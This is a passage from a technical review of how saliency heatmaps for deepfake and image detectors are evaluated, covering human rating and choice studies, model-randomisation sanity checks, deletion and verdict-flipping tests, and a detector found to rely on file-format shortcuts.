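Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts*, tested whether detectors use the visible flaws in generated pictures. Twelve annotators outlined the flaws, with three people working on each picture in turn, which gave 3,035 annotated fakes. The seven detectors tested were not consistently more accurate on pictures with visible flaws than on pictures without any, as they should have been if they relied on those flaws. This result is especially useful because it does not depend on a heatmap. The detectors' heatmaps also matched the outlines poorly, and FatFormer's mostly highlighted smooth backgrounds,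 but the heatmaps may still be faithful to what the detectors used.

### Whether faithfulness was already settled

Poletti and colleagues distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, but leave faithfulness aside because they say it "has already been thoroughly established in the original publications of the methods". Their conclusions depend on this assumption, because a heatmap can match people's clicks without being faithful.

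The assumption is doubtful. Two of the 16 methods are Grad-CAM and a variant called HiResCAM. The title of the paper that introduced HiResCAM, which Poletti and colleagues cite, recommends it over Grad-CAM "for faithful explanations", so at least one of the original publications disputes the faithfulness of another method on the list. Poletti and colleagues also compared the methods on a single detector and found that SHAP and occlusion produced maps distinctly different from the rest. Both kinds of map could be correct, but closeness to human clicks cannot show which one describes what the detector relied on.

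A method that works on one model may not work on another. LIME, for example, approximates a model's scores with a weighted sum, so its map is only as good as that approximation. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) checked the fit on six image networks in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* and found that the sum accounted for only about 43% to 60% of the variation in the scores. Researchers have to repeat this kind of check for each new detector.

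### Training a detector to look where people look

One response to detectors that ignore the evidence people see is to train them to use it. *I-SPAI* (Hrvatič, Peer and colleagues, International Joint Conference on Biometrics, 2026) compared three ways of doing this. The researchers made fakes by altering a copy of a real face and blending it back onto the original. The 435 participants saw pairs of real and fake pictures, chose the fake, ticked the types of flaw they noticed and marked suspicious squares on a 10 by 10 grid. Most of the training pictures were marked by only about two people each.

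One group of detectors learned to predict the type of flaw as well as the verdict. Another learned to predict the human map, either alongside the verdict or as a step before it. A third method, CYBORG, penalised the detector when its heatmap differed from the human map. The table shows the average AUC on four collections of deepfakes that none of the detectors had trained on.

| Human information used in training | Extra pretraining on blended faces | Mean AUC |
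|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.812 |
| Types of flaw | No | 0.798 |
| Types of flaw | Yes | 0.817 |
| Human map, predicted alongside the verdict | Yes | 0.815 |
| Human map, predicted before the verdict | Yes | 0.822 |
| Human map, through the CYBORG penalty | Yes | 0.804 |

Hrvatič and colleagues conclude that location is the most transferable form of human knowledge for this task, but their evidence is weak. The best detector beat the baseline by 0.010, and each average has a standard error of 0.006. It also had extra pretraining that the baseline lacked, and this pretraining alone raised the flaw-type detector's score from 0.798 to 0.817. Comparing the best detector with one that had the extra pretraining but no human marks would settle whether the marks helped, but the table doesn't include such a detector. The maps the best detector learned to draw also didn't reliably locate the manipulation,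 so if the human marks did help, it was probably not by teaching the detector to find the altered area.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, studied the same idea with shortcuts they controlled. They pasted pictures of clothes onto unrelated photographs and trained networks to name the garment. Depending on the version, a coloured square in the corner, the background or a tint over the whole picture usually predicted the garment. They used the garment's outline in place of human marks. They then tested the networks on pictures where the shortcut no longer predicted the garment.

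Training some networks to keep their heatmaps on the garment raised the share of heat there by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy without the shortcut by at most 1.6 points. Using the outline to add training pictures of the garment on a plain background raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, although it improved the heatmaps less. This helped least with the tint, which also covers the garment and so remains when the background is removed. A compression shortcut in a deepfake detector would present the same difficulty.

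Fidelity, Dembinsky and colleagues' term for faithfulness, did not consistently rise or fall with either of the other measures. They tested it by altering the pixels the heatmap ranked most important and checking whether the network changed its answer. In one case with the coloured square, a combination of the training methods made the network more accurate without the shortcut and more reliant on the garment, and made its heatmaps more plausible, but fidelity fell. They think the training increased the heatmap's focus on the garment more than it increased the network's reliance on it. Plausibility improved most clearly for heatmaps similar to the kind used in training, and less for occlusion, LIME and SHAP. The experiment used small artificial pictures, so the size of these effects may not carry over to real detectors.

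These results show why agreement with human marks loses its value as evidence once a detector has been trained to produce it. Suppose a detector that relies on the mouth produces a matching heatmap 80% of the time, and one that relies on compression does so 20% of the time. A match then multiplies by four the odds that the detector relies on the mouth. If training rewards both for matching, and both now match 95% of the time, a match doesn't change the odds. Dembinsky and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

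Training on human marks can still work, but showing this takes evidence other than a closer match with the marks. Xiao and colleagues trained detectors to direct their attention to the flaws people had outlined, and the detectors became better at recognising fakes from other datasets. That improvement on new data is a reason to think that their behaviour changed.

### Similar predictions, different heatmaps

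A model that reaches the same judgements as people may not use the same evidence. Re Depaolini and Hasson trained models to predict how authentic AI-generated pictures look to people, using 1,367 pictures that 25 people had rated. They trained a small predictor on top of each of six existing image networks, which they left unchanged. Predictions from the two best networks, Barlow Twins and DenseNet161, correlated with the human ratings at 0.62 and 0.63. Noise in the ratings limits any model to a correlation of about 0.82.

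The heatmaps from different networks were much less alike than these scores suggest. When the researchers retrained the predictor ten times on the same network, the Grad-CAM maps stayed similar, with average correlations from 0.78 to 0.99. This stability is less impressive than it looks, because they retrained only the small predictor on top of the network. Between networks, the correlations were mostly low to moderate for Grad-CAM, lower for LIME, and close to zero on average for a method that masks small squares of pixels. Some of that disagreement may be noise, since masking produces very fine-grained maps. The networks did agree on some pictures.

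Two older networks, VGG16 and VGG19, predicted the authenticity ratings about as well as some of the others, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.56. But people tend to rate sharp, well-made pictures as more authentic, and these models had learned to recognise quality. The correlations almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for separate ratings of image quality. The models' Grad-CAM maps were among the most stable in the study, so a researcher who tested only VGG could easily have mistaken signs of quality for the cues people use to judge authenticity.

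## Studies that ask people to rate or choose heatmaps

Some studies show people heatmaps and ask what they think of them, whereas the participants who clicked on or outlined flaws never saw a heatmap. In a rating study, participants give each map a score, for example from 1 to 5. In a forced-choice study, they see several maps of the same picture and pick the best one. Choosing is easier than scoring, and it isn't affected by some people scoring more generously than others. But participants in a forced-choice study have to pick a winner even if every map is poor. Ratings can show that all the maps are poor, if participants are willing to give low scores.

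### What the question asks

People's answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In the 2026 conference paper *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues asked the same raters six questions, including "Is the explanation easy to understand?", which measures acceptability, and "Is the provided explanation consistent with how I would explain the predicted class?", which measures plausibility. In their example, a heatmap that highlights a dog to explain the label "cat" is easy to understand but makes no sense as a reason for the label.

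Questions about trust can refer to the explanation or to the model's classification. Kazmierczak and colleagues asked whether the explanation can be trusted. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, asked people how far they agreed with the statement "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." Someone who can see that a picture shows a dog may trust the label "dog" whatever the map looks like. Another of their statements was "The explanation provides sufficient information to understand the model's decision." Participants had no way to check what had driven the decision, so they could report only whether they felt they understood it, not whether the explanation was faithful.

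People's answers also depend on whose needs the question mentions. In *XPlainVerse* (2026), people who compared written explanations of deepfakes preferred the complex version for themselves (49% to 34%) but considered the simple version more useful to ordinary users (47% to 38%).

Some studies ask people to rate heatmaps without defining what makes one good. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, asked participants to rate "how good" the AI was at explaining the cat or dog in a picture. One person might take "good" to mean clear, while another might take it to mean that the map covers the whole animal. The instructions also told them that the heatmaps show which parts the AI used, so participants had no reason to doubt this.

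### Votes on fake faces

Two studies from 2021 asked people to choose between heatmaps for deepfakes. The deepfakes were StyleGAN portraits and face-swapped videos, so the rankings may not hold for newer generators. The studies still show that people's choices are hard to interpret.

Wang, Oramas and Tuytelaars (2021), in *Towards Human-Understandable Visual Explanations*, addressed the problem that detectors recognised generated faces by very fine detail, which people can hardly see. They first tested a bilateral filter, which blurs fine detail but keeps edges, on artificial pictures in which one class had both faint stripes across the image and a small white square. The model's heatmap mostly covered the striped areas until the pictures were filtered, when it highlighted the square instead. They then trained one face detector on ordinary pictures and another on filtered ones.

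In the vote, 84 participants each saw 20 fake faces, with one map from each detector, and answered the question "Which explanation heatmap is closer to your idea that the image is fake?" The maps from the filtered detector won 71% of the votes, and 69 of the 84 people chose them more often than the others.

This is good evidence that people found those maps more plausible, since the question was about their own idea of why the image was fake. But the maps came from different detectors, an ordinary one that was 99.97% accurate and a filtered one that was 98.57% accurate. When Wang and colleagues gave the ordinary detector smoothed pictures, its accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing. It evidently relied on fine detail, which can occur anywhere in a generated picture, and in the paper's main example its map highlighted almost the entire image. The map people liked less may therefore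 have described its detector fairly well.

Wang and colleagues also ran a deletion test, removing the pixels that each map ranked highest and measuring the detector's accuracy. Removing the top fifth reduced the filtered detector's accuracy almost to chance, as one would expect from a faithful map. The ordinary detector was still about 99% accurate, although removing a random fifth of the pixels reduced its accuracy to chance. In their explanation, scattered deletions disturb the fine pattern across the whole picture, while the top-ranked pixels sit close together. They conclude that deletion tests do not suit a detector that relies on such a pattern. The vote could not show whether the unpopular map was faithful, and the deletion test did not show it either.

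After the survey, 73% of participants said they had become better at recognising fakes, and 92% said the heatmaps had helped. The paper presents this as a sign that the maps can teach people to do the task themselves, but it reports no test of whether participants had improved.

*What's wrong with this video?* (Pino, Carman and Bestagini, 2021) used a looser format. For each of ten pairs of videos, 67 participants guessed which video was fake, and they were right 85% of the time. After each guess, they learned the answer, saw the fake again with four heatmaps, and picked any heatmaps they agreed with, or none. They had probably already formed their own view of what was wrong with the video, so their agreement again mostly measures plausibility.

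The table shows the picks alongside two of Pino and colleagues' measurements of the maps. Stability is the correlation between the maps for consecutive frames. Centredness is the share of the squared heat that falls in a central square with half the area of the frame.

| Map | Share of picks | Stability | Centredness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 31% | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Attention layer built into the detector | 26% | 0.74 | 0.53 |
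| Grad-CAM | 23% | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Three attention layers combined (LTPA) | 19% | 0.80 | 0.64 |

SHAP was the most popular map but the least stable, while Grad-CAM scored best on both measures but came third in the vote. Both maps explained the same detector, so this comparison is better controlled than the one in Wang and colleagues' study. Pino and colleagues rightly conclude that people's preferences do not always match objective measures. However, these measures do not show that Grad-CAM was the better explanation, because a fixed blob in the centre of every frame would score a perfect 1 on both.

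SHAP's win was also narrow, as participants picked it in only about a third of their answers. Its lead over Grad-CAM was statistically significant, but not its lead over the built-in attention layer. The significance test counted each answer separately, although the 670 answers concerned only 20 videos and the favourite map depended mostly on the video. Another 20 videos might have produced a different order. Pino and colleagues suggest that the favourite varied because the fakes were made with different techniques. People may simply have picked whichever map covered the flaw they had just noticed.

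### Who is asked

Preferences also differed between groups with different backgrounds in *SNIPPET* (Yang, Joukovsky and colleagues, 2024), which compared Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation, attention rollout and Transformer Attribution on fake faces. Most people favoured rollout, which traces how information from each patch of the image passes through the layers of a vision transformer. People without relevant knowledge often found that the heatmaps weren't enough to help them understand.

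*SNIPPET* found a problem among non-experts that a forced choice alone would have hidden, because most people can choose the same map even when they find none of the options adequate. This finding is also a reason not to assume that moderators or fact-checkers will share the preferences of computer science students, who are easier to recruit.

A very large number of ratings does not solve this problem. Kazmierczak and colleagues collected 633,000 ratings of explanations for ordinary photographs, covering 20 methods, but from only 24 people, or about 26,000 ratings each. The ratings show in detail how those 24 people see many explanations. They tended to prefer heatmaps to lists of concepts, and they liked LIME and SHAP, consistent with SHAP's success in the deepfake survey. They also rated heatmaps from ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, higher than those from two transformer-based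 models. Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that this may be because ResNet-50 was central to the development of many heatmap methods.

### What raters forgive

Mohseni and colleagues compared people's ratings of heatmaps with a reference that other people had made. For each picture, ten people marked the areas that best represented the cat or dog, and the researchers combined their marks into a human map. A separate group of 200 people then rated Grad-CAM heatmaps for the same pictures on a scale from 1 to 10.

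If ratings measured plausibility well, they should have followed the human map closely. The correlation was only 0.43, so agreement with the human map accounted for about 18% of the variation in ratings. The correlation with a plain outline of the animal was 0.27. No participant rated any map below 3, although several maps matched both references poorly. The pictures for those maps contained more than one animal, and the heatmap marked only one. Mohseni and colleagues think participants may not have looked carefully enough to notice the omission.

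Participants were also more critical when a heatmap missed part of the animal than when it highlighted the background. They rated LIME maps lower than Grad-CAM maps of the same pictures and classifier, and the match with the human map didn't explain the difference. Mohseni and colleagues attribute it to style, because LIME's patches look blocky and Grad-CAM's maps look smooth. But the two methods also highlight different pixels, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of appearance.

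Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, isolated the effect of how a map is drawn by showing people the same maps in different styles. They divided 90 people into three equal groups. One group saw Grad-CAM maps as coloured heatmaps, one as contour lines, and one as plain masks that marked only the areas above a cut-off. For each picture, participants saw nine drawings of one map with different display settings and ticked every drawing they thought captured the object well. The researchers chose maps that fitted the object imperfectly, because display settings matter little when a map is clearly right or clearly wrong.

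On average, participants accepted 3.6 of the nine drawings when the map covered too much and 2.4 when it covered too little. Some settings hid most of the heat, so many rejections were to be expected. Averaged over all maps, the type of display had no significant effect, but its influence depended on how well the map fitted. For maps that covered too much, people accepted an average of 4.2 drawings with contour lines, 3.9 with colour and 2.6 with masks. As the overlap between map and object increased, approval rose almost twice as fast for colour and contours as for masks. With colour, people can discount the fainter areas, while a mask gives every marked area the same weight.

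The underlying maps were identical, so these differences are not evidence about the model. A developer could raise a map's ratings by adjusting a slider. Zhao and colleagues built a prototype that predicts how people will respond at each setting. They intend it to help designers communicate clearly, but it could be used to make a poor map look convincing. In the 34-person study by Baldassarre and colleagues, people also preferred one way of displaying the same heat to another.

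Mohseni and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both found that people object less to a heatmap that covers too much than to one that covers too little. This is a problem for small edits. If someone has altered only the mouth, a heatmap over the entire face includes the edit and may get a good rating, but it does little to help a moderator find the edit. This tolerance probably has a limit, since Wang and colleagues' participants usually rejected the broader maps. But they were looking for signs of a fake, and nobody had told them which object the heatmap should cover.

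### More trust in a less accurate model

Bhusal and colleagues' study is a recent example of how ratings can mislead. They trained image classifiers in three ways and compared the gradient maps. Ordinary training gave noisy maps. Adversarial training, which uses pictures altered slightly to fool the model, gave sparser ones. Adding a step that smooths the activity inside the network made the maps more coherent. Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision rated maps for 20 small pictures, half of them clothing images (Fashion-MNIST) and half everyday objects (CIFAR-10). The students did not know which model had produced which map.

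The paired figures in the table are for clothing and everyday objects. The faithfulness score measures how much the model's output falls when the highlighted pixels are removed, and higher is better.

| Training | Accuracy | Faithfulness score | Sufficiency (1–5) | Trust (1–5) | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% / 90.9% | 0.22 / 0.20 | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
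| Adversarial | 79.9% / 80.5% | 0.21 / 0.23 | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 80.3% / 80.8% | 0.23 / 0.24 | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

Trust in the classification rose by about a point on the five-point scale, although the adversarially trained models made about twice as many mistakes on ordinary pictures. The faithfulness scores changed much less than the ratings. Participants' comments suggest they were responding to how the maps looked. They often called the ordinary maps "too noisy" and praised the smoothed ones for matching the object.

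The extra trust may have been justified. Under deliberate attack, accuracy on everyday objects was 54.3% with adversarial training and 4.8% without it, so someone who expects attacks has good reason to prefer the adversarially trained model. But the students could not have learned this from the maps. Bhusal and colleagues describe their method as a path towards more trustworthy heatmaps, but the ratings show only that people reported more trust. Raters who knew the field gave even the best maps an average score only slightly above the midpoint of the scale.

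### When nobody can read a faithful map

One argument for rating studies is that an explanation has to be readable to be useful. Kazmierczak and colleagues warn that an explanation can be faithful to the model and still be unintelligible to its users. A fact-checker who can't understand a heatmap gains nothing from its accuracy. Acceptability is therefore a legitimate aim, and asking people is the obvious way to measure it. Rating studies can show which display a particular audience finds clearest, and whether that audience finds any of the options good enough. People may also be able to separate clarity from accuracy when researchers ask about both. In *LayLens* (2025), 15 participants rated simplified written explanations of deepfakes as clearer and easier to understand than complex ones, but not significantly more accurate.

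But ratings cannot show whether a heatmap faithfully reflects the detector, since detectors that rely on different cues can produce the same heatmap. Kazmierczak and colleagues, for example, built an automatic scorer that learns to predict people's ratings from the explanation and the class label, plus the picture for heatmaps, without using the classifier itself. They propose using its score alongside a separate measure of faithfulness.

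Wang and colleagues' more ambitious answer is to change the detector. They argue that people cannot understand any explanation of a detector if they can see none of the cues it uses. On this view, a heatmap can be both faithful and readable only if the detector relies on visible cues. Changing the detector is therefore the purpose of their method, although it makes the vote in their study harder to interpret.

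Accuracy fell by only 1.4 percentage points for their StyleGAN portraits. The drop may be much larger elsewhere, as it was for the video detector that Baldassarre and colleagues trained on footage smoothed with the same type of filter.

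## Tests of whether a heatmap reflects the detector

People cannot tell by looking whether a heatmap is faithful to the detector, but researchers who can run the detector can test this without asking anyone's opinion. They can change the detector and check whether the heatmap changes, or change the picture where the heatmap is hottest and check whether the detector's score changes. Both tests need fairly few resources, but each can fail a faithful heatmap or pass an unfaithful one.

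### Scrambling the model

An edge detector is a simple filter that outlines the objects in a picture. Its output looks much like a heatmap, although it uses nothing from the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, worried that some heatmap methods do little more than detect edges. Heatmaps from such methods would look sensible whatever the model had learned.

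The paper proposed two tests. One replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and computes the heatmap again for the same picture. The cascading version of this test starts with the layer nearest the output and works back towards the input, comparing the heatmaps at every step. The other test trains a copy of the model on the same pictures with shuffled labels. The copy can memorise its training pictures but does no better than chance on new ones. If its heatmaps match the original model's, the original's heatmaps cannot be showing what it learned about the labels.

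For the simple model f = w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub>, the gradient map is (w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub>), so new weights always give a new map. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM also passed the test on real networks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed however much of the network the researchers scrambled.

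The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the maps were compared. After several blocks of the network were scrambled, the outline of a bird was still visible, and the ranking of pixels by absolute heat stayed similar. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, changed almost at once, and the correlation between the signed maps fell to zero, which anyone comparing the maps by eye could have missed.

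Some heatmaps still do poorly on this check. In *FedXCrop* (2026), which tests a classifier of crop diseases, SmoothGrad maps had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the researchers scrambled the final classifier, compared with 0.39 for Grad-CAM. SmoothGrad also pointed to the diseased spots more often, but the paper warns against taking this at face value. Other maps do better on the check than their appearance suggests. Those in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) look like the output of an edge detector, but their correlation with maps from a fully scrambled model was only 0.28.

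### Disputes over the scrambling test

A method can fail this test when each photograph shows one centred object, because even an untrained network may respond mostly to the object, which is also what a good classifier should use. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore built tasks in which what a good classifier should use differs from what an untrained network responds to. They joined pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object that belonged to a particular group. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photograph for the trained network and both photographs for an untrained one. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed this version of the test. The same objection applies to deepfake detectors that work on a centred crop of a face.

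Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) raise two further objections in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. First, a method that draws random noise gets an excellent result, because one patch of noise doesn't resemble another. The test therefore favours noisy methods, such as plain gradients. Second, scrambling from the top leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above can't respond to it either, so a faithful map should show the grass as unimportant both before and after scrambling. Some networks also have connections that carry activity past a layer unchanged. Scrambling that layer may hardly affect the network's output, in which case a faithful map should hardly change either.

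Binder and colleagues also compared the maps with the effect of covering parts of the picture with a blurred copy. In this test, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients and Integrated Gradients, although it had done worse than both in the scrambling test.

The measure of similarity also affects the result. Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps without negative values, so a map can appear to fail the test even when its hottest regions have moved. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one kind of map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after the researchers scrambled every weight, but the hottest tenths of the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

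These objections don't refute the principle that a method explains nothing about a model if it would draw the same map for any model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) therefore calls the checks necessary but not sufficient. The objections do show that a high similarity score is weak evidence that a method ignores the model, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic.

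### Deleting the highlighted region

The deletion test alters the picture and leaves the detector unchanged. The researcher removes patches of the picture in order of heat, starting with the hottest, and runs the detector again after each step. If the heatmap is faithful, the score should fall early. Here is an invented example for a fake picture that the detector scores at 0.9.

| Share of the picture removed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% | Area under the curve | Average drop |
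|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the heatmap's order | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| In random order | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Some papers report the area under the curve, where lower is better, and others report the average drop (often called AOPC), where higher is better. An insertion test instead starts from a blank or blurred picture and restores the hottest patches first.

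Neither figure means much without a control, because some models lose confidence quickly whatever the researcher removes. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared heatmaps with a random order of pixels. For one convolutional network, the area was 0.544 with the heatmap and 0.508 with the random order, so the heatmap did slightly worse than the random order. For a vision transformer explained by attention rollout, the heatmap did better, with an area of 0.221 compared with 0.480 for the random order.

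The researcher also has to replace the deleted patch with something, and the model may react to the filler. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured this effect on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They ran the deletion test on 116 scans with four kinds of removal. Three filled the patch with black, white or the scan's lowest intensity. The fourth, attention masking, made the transformer skip the patch. The table gives the area under the curve for some of the maps.

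| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Every heatmap scored about the same as random removal when the test used black patches, but much better than random when it used attention masking. The black was far darker than anything in a real scan, so the patches themselves probably affected the model's output. A researcher who used only black patches could have concluded that all the heatmaps were worthless.

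Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because it adds nothing foreign to the picture. This is a good reason, but the technique works only on transformers. A test that separates the maps more widely also doesn't necessarily rank them correctly. Their classifier was right about only 57% of the scans, so the ranking may not hold for a more accurate classifier.

The comparison can also depend on how much of the picture is removed. With attention masking, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout tied over the whole curve, but Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead (0.110 to 0.117) over the first 30% of the picture removed. That difference is within the margin of error, but the early part of the curve is more relevant to someone who looks only at the hottest areas.

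The maps' appearance predicted these results poorly. In the malignant scan shown in the paper, all the maps designed to explain a particular class highlighted the lesion, but their scores differed widely. HiResCAM, whose creators recommended it over Grad-CAM for faithfulness, scored worse than Grad-CAM with every filler.

Deepfake detectors make the choice of filler harder. Blurring a patch removes fine traces that a detector may rely on, but it also creates a smooth area that could look manipulated. Kuturin and colleagues point out that filling the patch with an image generator, which gives natural-looking results elsewhere, would add the traces the detector is meant to find. If the original photograph is available, researchers can avoid both problems by pasting its pixels back in.

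Another problem is that when a detector scores a fake close to 1, such as 0.9999, it may lose much of its evidence before the score visibly drops. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026) found that this distorts the standard deletion test, and replaced it with a measure that ranks regions by their individual effects. On this measure, Grad-CAM's faithfulness rose with how well the detector recognised a generator's fakes (r = 0.94), so the maps were least faithful for the generators the detector handled worst, where a moderator most needs a way to check the verdict. The analysis covers only two convolutional detectors, both trained on face swaps.

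### Flipping the verdict

Researchers can alter a region, instead of removing it, until the detector's prediction changes. *Towards Quantitative Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods for Deepfake Detection* (Tsigos, Apostolidis and colleagues, 2024) did this with a detector trained on FaceForensics++.

1. They took a fake that the detector had recognised and computed a heatmap for the verdict.
2. They divided the picture into about 50 segments of similar pixels and chose the one, two or three segments with the highest average heat.
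3. They added faint noise to those segments only. An algorithm tried small random changes, estimated which ones raised the score for "real", and adjusted the noise accordingly, for up to 50 rounds.
4. They measured how many of the altered fakes the detector still recognised. If a map had found the most influential segments, accuracy should fall further.

Before the attack, the detector was 97.8% accurate on "DeepFakes" fakes, in which an autoencoder replaces the face. The table shows its accuracy on 1,270 of these pictures after the attack. The SOBOL method estimates how much of the variation in the score each region accounts for.

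| Method that chose the segments | One segment | Two segments | Three segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 73.5% | 44.0% | 24.5% |
| SHAP | 81.3% | 60.9% | 45.0% |
| SOBOL | 75.0% | 59.1% | 49.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 78.1% | 64.4% | 57.1% |
| RISE | 87.7% | 76.6% | 68.6% |

LIME did best here and in almost every test on the other three types of fake, and Tsigos and colleagues recommend it for this detector. However, LIME had an advantage because it scores segments, and the researchers gave it the same segments that they later attacked. They had to average the other methods' maps over segments that did not fit them. The order of the other methods also depends on the number of segments. SOBOL beat SHAP with one or two segments but lost to it with three.

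The study did not add the noise to randomly chosen segments as a control, so it can't show how much of the fall in accuracy would have happened anyway. Some of it might have, because noise designed to fool a detector can often succeed in places that had little to do with the original decision.

Tsigos and colleagues also compared their test with an earlier one by Gowrisankar and Thing, who had found that blanking or blurring parts of a face could make a detector more likely to call it fake. Both tests therefore use faint noise instead. The earlier test computes the heatmap on the real picture and then attacks the same places in its fake counterpart. In that test, run on 150 pictures of each type, SOBOL came first for three of the four types. For the DeepFakes type, LIME was the best of the five methods in the new test but the worst in the earlier one. Tsigos and colleagues argue that their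 version is closer to what users need, since users want to know why a picture is fake. This is a convincing reason to prefer their test, but LIME's lead still depends on whether the heatmap explains a "fake" verdict or a "real" one.

### A detector that recognised file formats

Even a perfectly faithful heatmap would mislead if nobody had checked what the detector learned. Kuturin and colleagues found this problem before they tested any heatmaps. They wanted to detect generated photographs in online product reviews, which customers can use to claim refunds. They collected 169,751 real photographs and made 16,776 fakes with ten generators.

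Their strongest detector scored 0.9999 on a test set with no products from the training set. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing would give about 0.09, the share of fakes in the test set. But the service that hosted the real photographs had stored them as WebP files, while the fakes were JPEGs. When the researchers converted the test fakes to WebP, the score fell to 0.7254, because the detector had mostly been recognising the file format.

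The conversion might have destroyed genuine traces of generation, so it was also tested on five public detectors. Their scores changed by at most 0.07. This is only mildly reassuring, because the best of the five scored just 0.300 before the conversion.

In their first repair, the researchers converted the training fakes to WebP and retrained the detector. It scored 0.9976 on test fakes converted the same way. But on fakes in their original JPEG format, its median estimated probability that a picture was fake was 0.0004, and it caught only 24.7% of them. All the training fakes had passed through the researchers' own converter and none of the real photographs had, so the detector had learned to recognise the converter. In a small manual check, it labelled every converted picture as fake, including real photographs.

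In the second repair, the researchers put real and fake pictures through the same final resizing and conversion. They also removed 44 hand-designed measurements of noise and frequency, because these respond strongly to compression. The score on original files rose from 0.673 to 0.854. To find out which change had helped, they trained the detector three times with each of the four combinations of the two changes.

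| Pictures converted before training | With the 44 measurements | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes only | 0.680 | 0.716 |
| Real and fake | 0.892 | 0.857 |

Treating both classes alike produced the gain, which averaged 0.176. Removing the measurements helped slightly while the shortcut was available but hurt slightly once the shortcut was gone. Kuturin and colleagues therefore chose the detector in the lower left of the table.

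That detector is better, but its output still depends on how a file has been saved. Saving 3,000 test pictures in eight different ways switched its classification between "real" and "fake" at least once for 33.0% of all the pictures and 59.1% of the generated ones.

### Seventeen maps against random noise

The heatmap tests used this repaired detector on 200 locally edited photographs and 60 fully generated ones. A heatmap passed if blurring the areas it ranked highest lowered the detector's output more than blurring areas in the order given by a random-noise map, and the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above zero. Each drop was divided by the difference between the detector's output for the intact picture and its output for a fully blurred one, so an advantage of 0.1 is a tenth of that difference.

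Of the 17 maps, 12 passed on the edited photographs and 8 on the generated ones. Chance alone would produce about one pass in 34 comparisons. The table shows some of the results, and a dagger marks an interval that includes zero. Pixel average precision measures agreement with the tampering masks.

| Map | Advantage, edited | Advantage, generated | Pixel average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 | 0.256 |
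| Attention rollout | 0.159 | 0.078 | 0.360 |
| Combined region map | 0.155 | 0.059 | 0.466 |
| LayerCAM | 0.025† | 0.015† | 0.164 |
| Grad-CAM for transformers | 0.006† | −0.042 | 0.112 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002† | −0.016† | 0.183 |
| Central blob (control) | 0.037† | −0.058 | 0.462 |
| Edge map (control) | 0.015† | −0.037† | 0.380 |

None of the three Grad-CAM variants showed a reliable advantage, and one did worse than random noise on generated pictures. This is surprising because Grad-CAM passed the original scrambling test and was among the best methods on the MRI scans. The difference may come from the detector or from how the researchers adapted Grad-CAM to a transformer, which requires several choices that can change the map considerably. In either case, a method that did well on other models still needs to be tested on the detector at hand.

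RISE, which covers a picture with many random masks and averages the masks weighted by the model's output, had the largest advantage on the edited photographs, at 0.177. But only 5 of its 200 maps contained any positive values, so a display that showed only evidence for "fake" would have been blank for the other 195. The deletion test uses only the order of the patches, so a map can do well on it even if a moderator would see nothing on such a display.

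The results also depended on whether the detector responded to the pictures at all. The detector from the first repair had classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, and no map beat random noise on them. The maps were explanations of an output that hardly changed. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that a ranking of heatmap methods depends on the detector, and they warn that failing the test doesn't prove a method is uninformative.

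### A central blob and leaking edits

The central blob agreed with the masks about as well as the best map did (0.462 against 0.466), but it never passed the deletion test. Occlusion passed easily but agreed with the masks much less. Ranking maps by agreement with the masks would therefore place the blob, which ignores the detector, far above occlusion, which finds what changes the detector's score.

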